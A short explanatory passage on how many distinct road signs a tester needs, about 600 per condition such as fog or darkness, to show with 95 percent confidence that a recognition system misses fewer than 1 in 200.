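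The number of signs matters as much as their variety. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system misses fewer than 1 sign in 200, a tester needs about 600 different signs without a miss, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. The tester needs that many for each condition, such as fog or darkness, that the manufacturer wants the claim to cover. Six hundred frames of a single sign would not be enough, because misses on the same sign are correlated.
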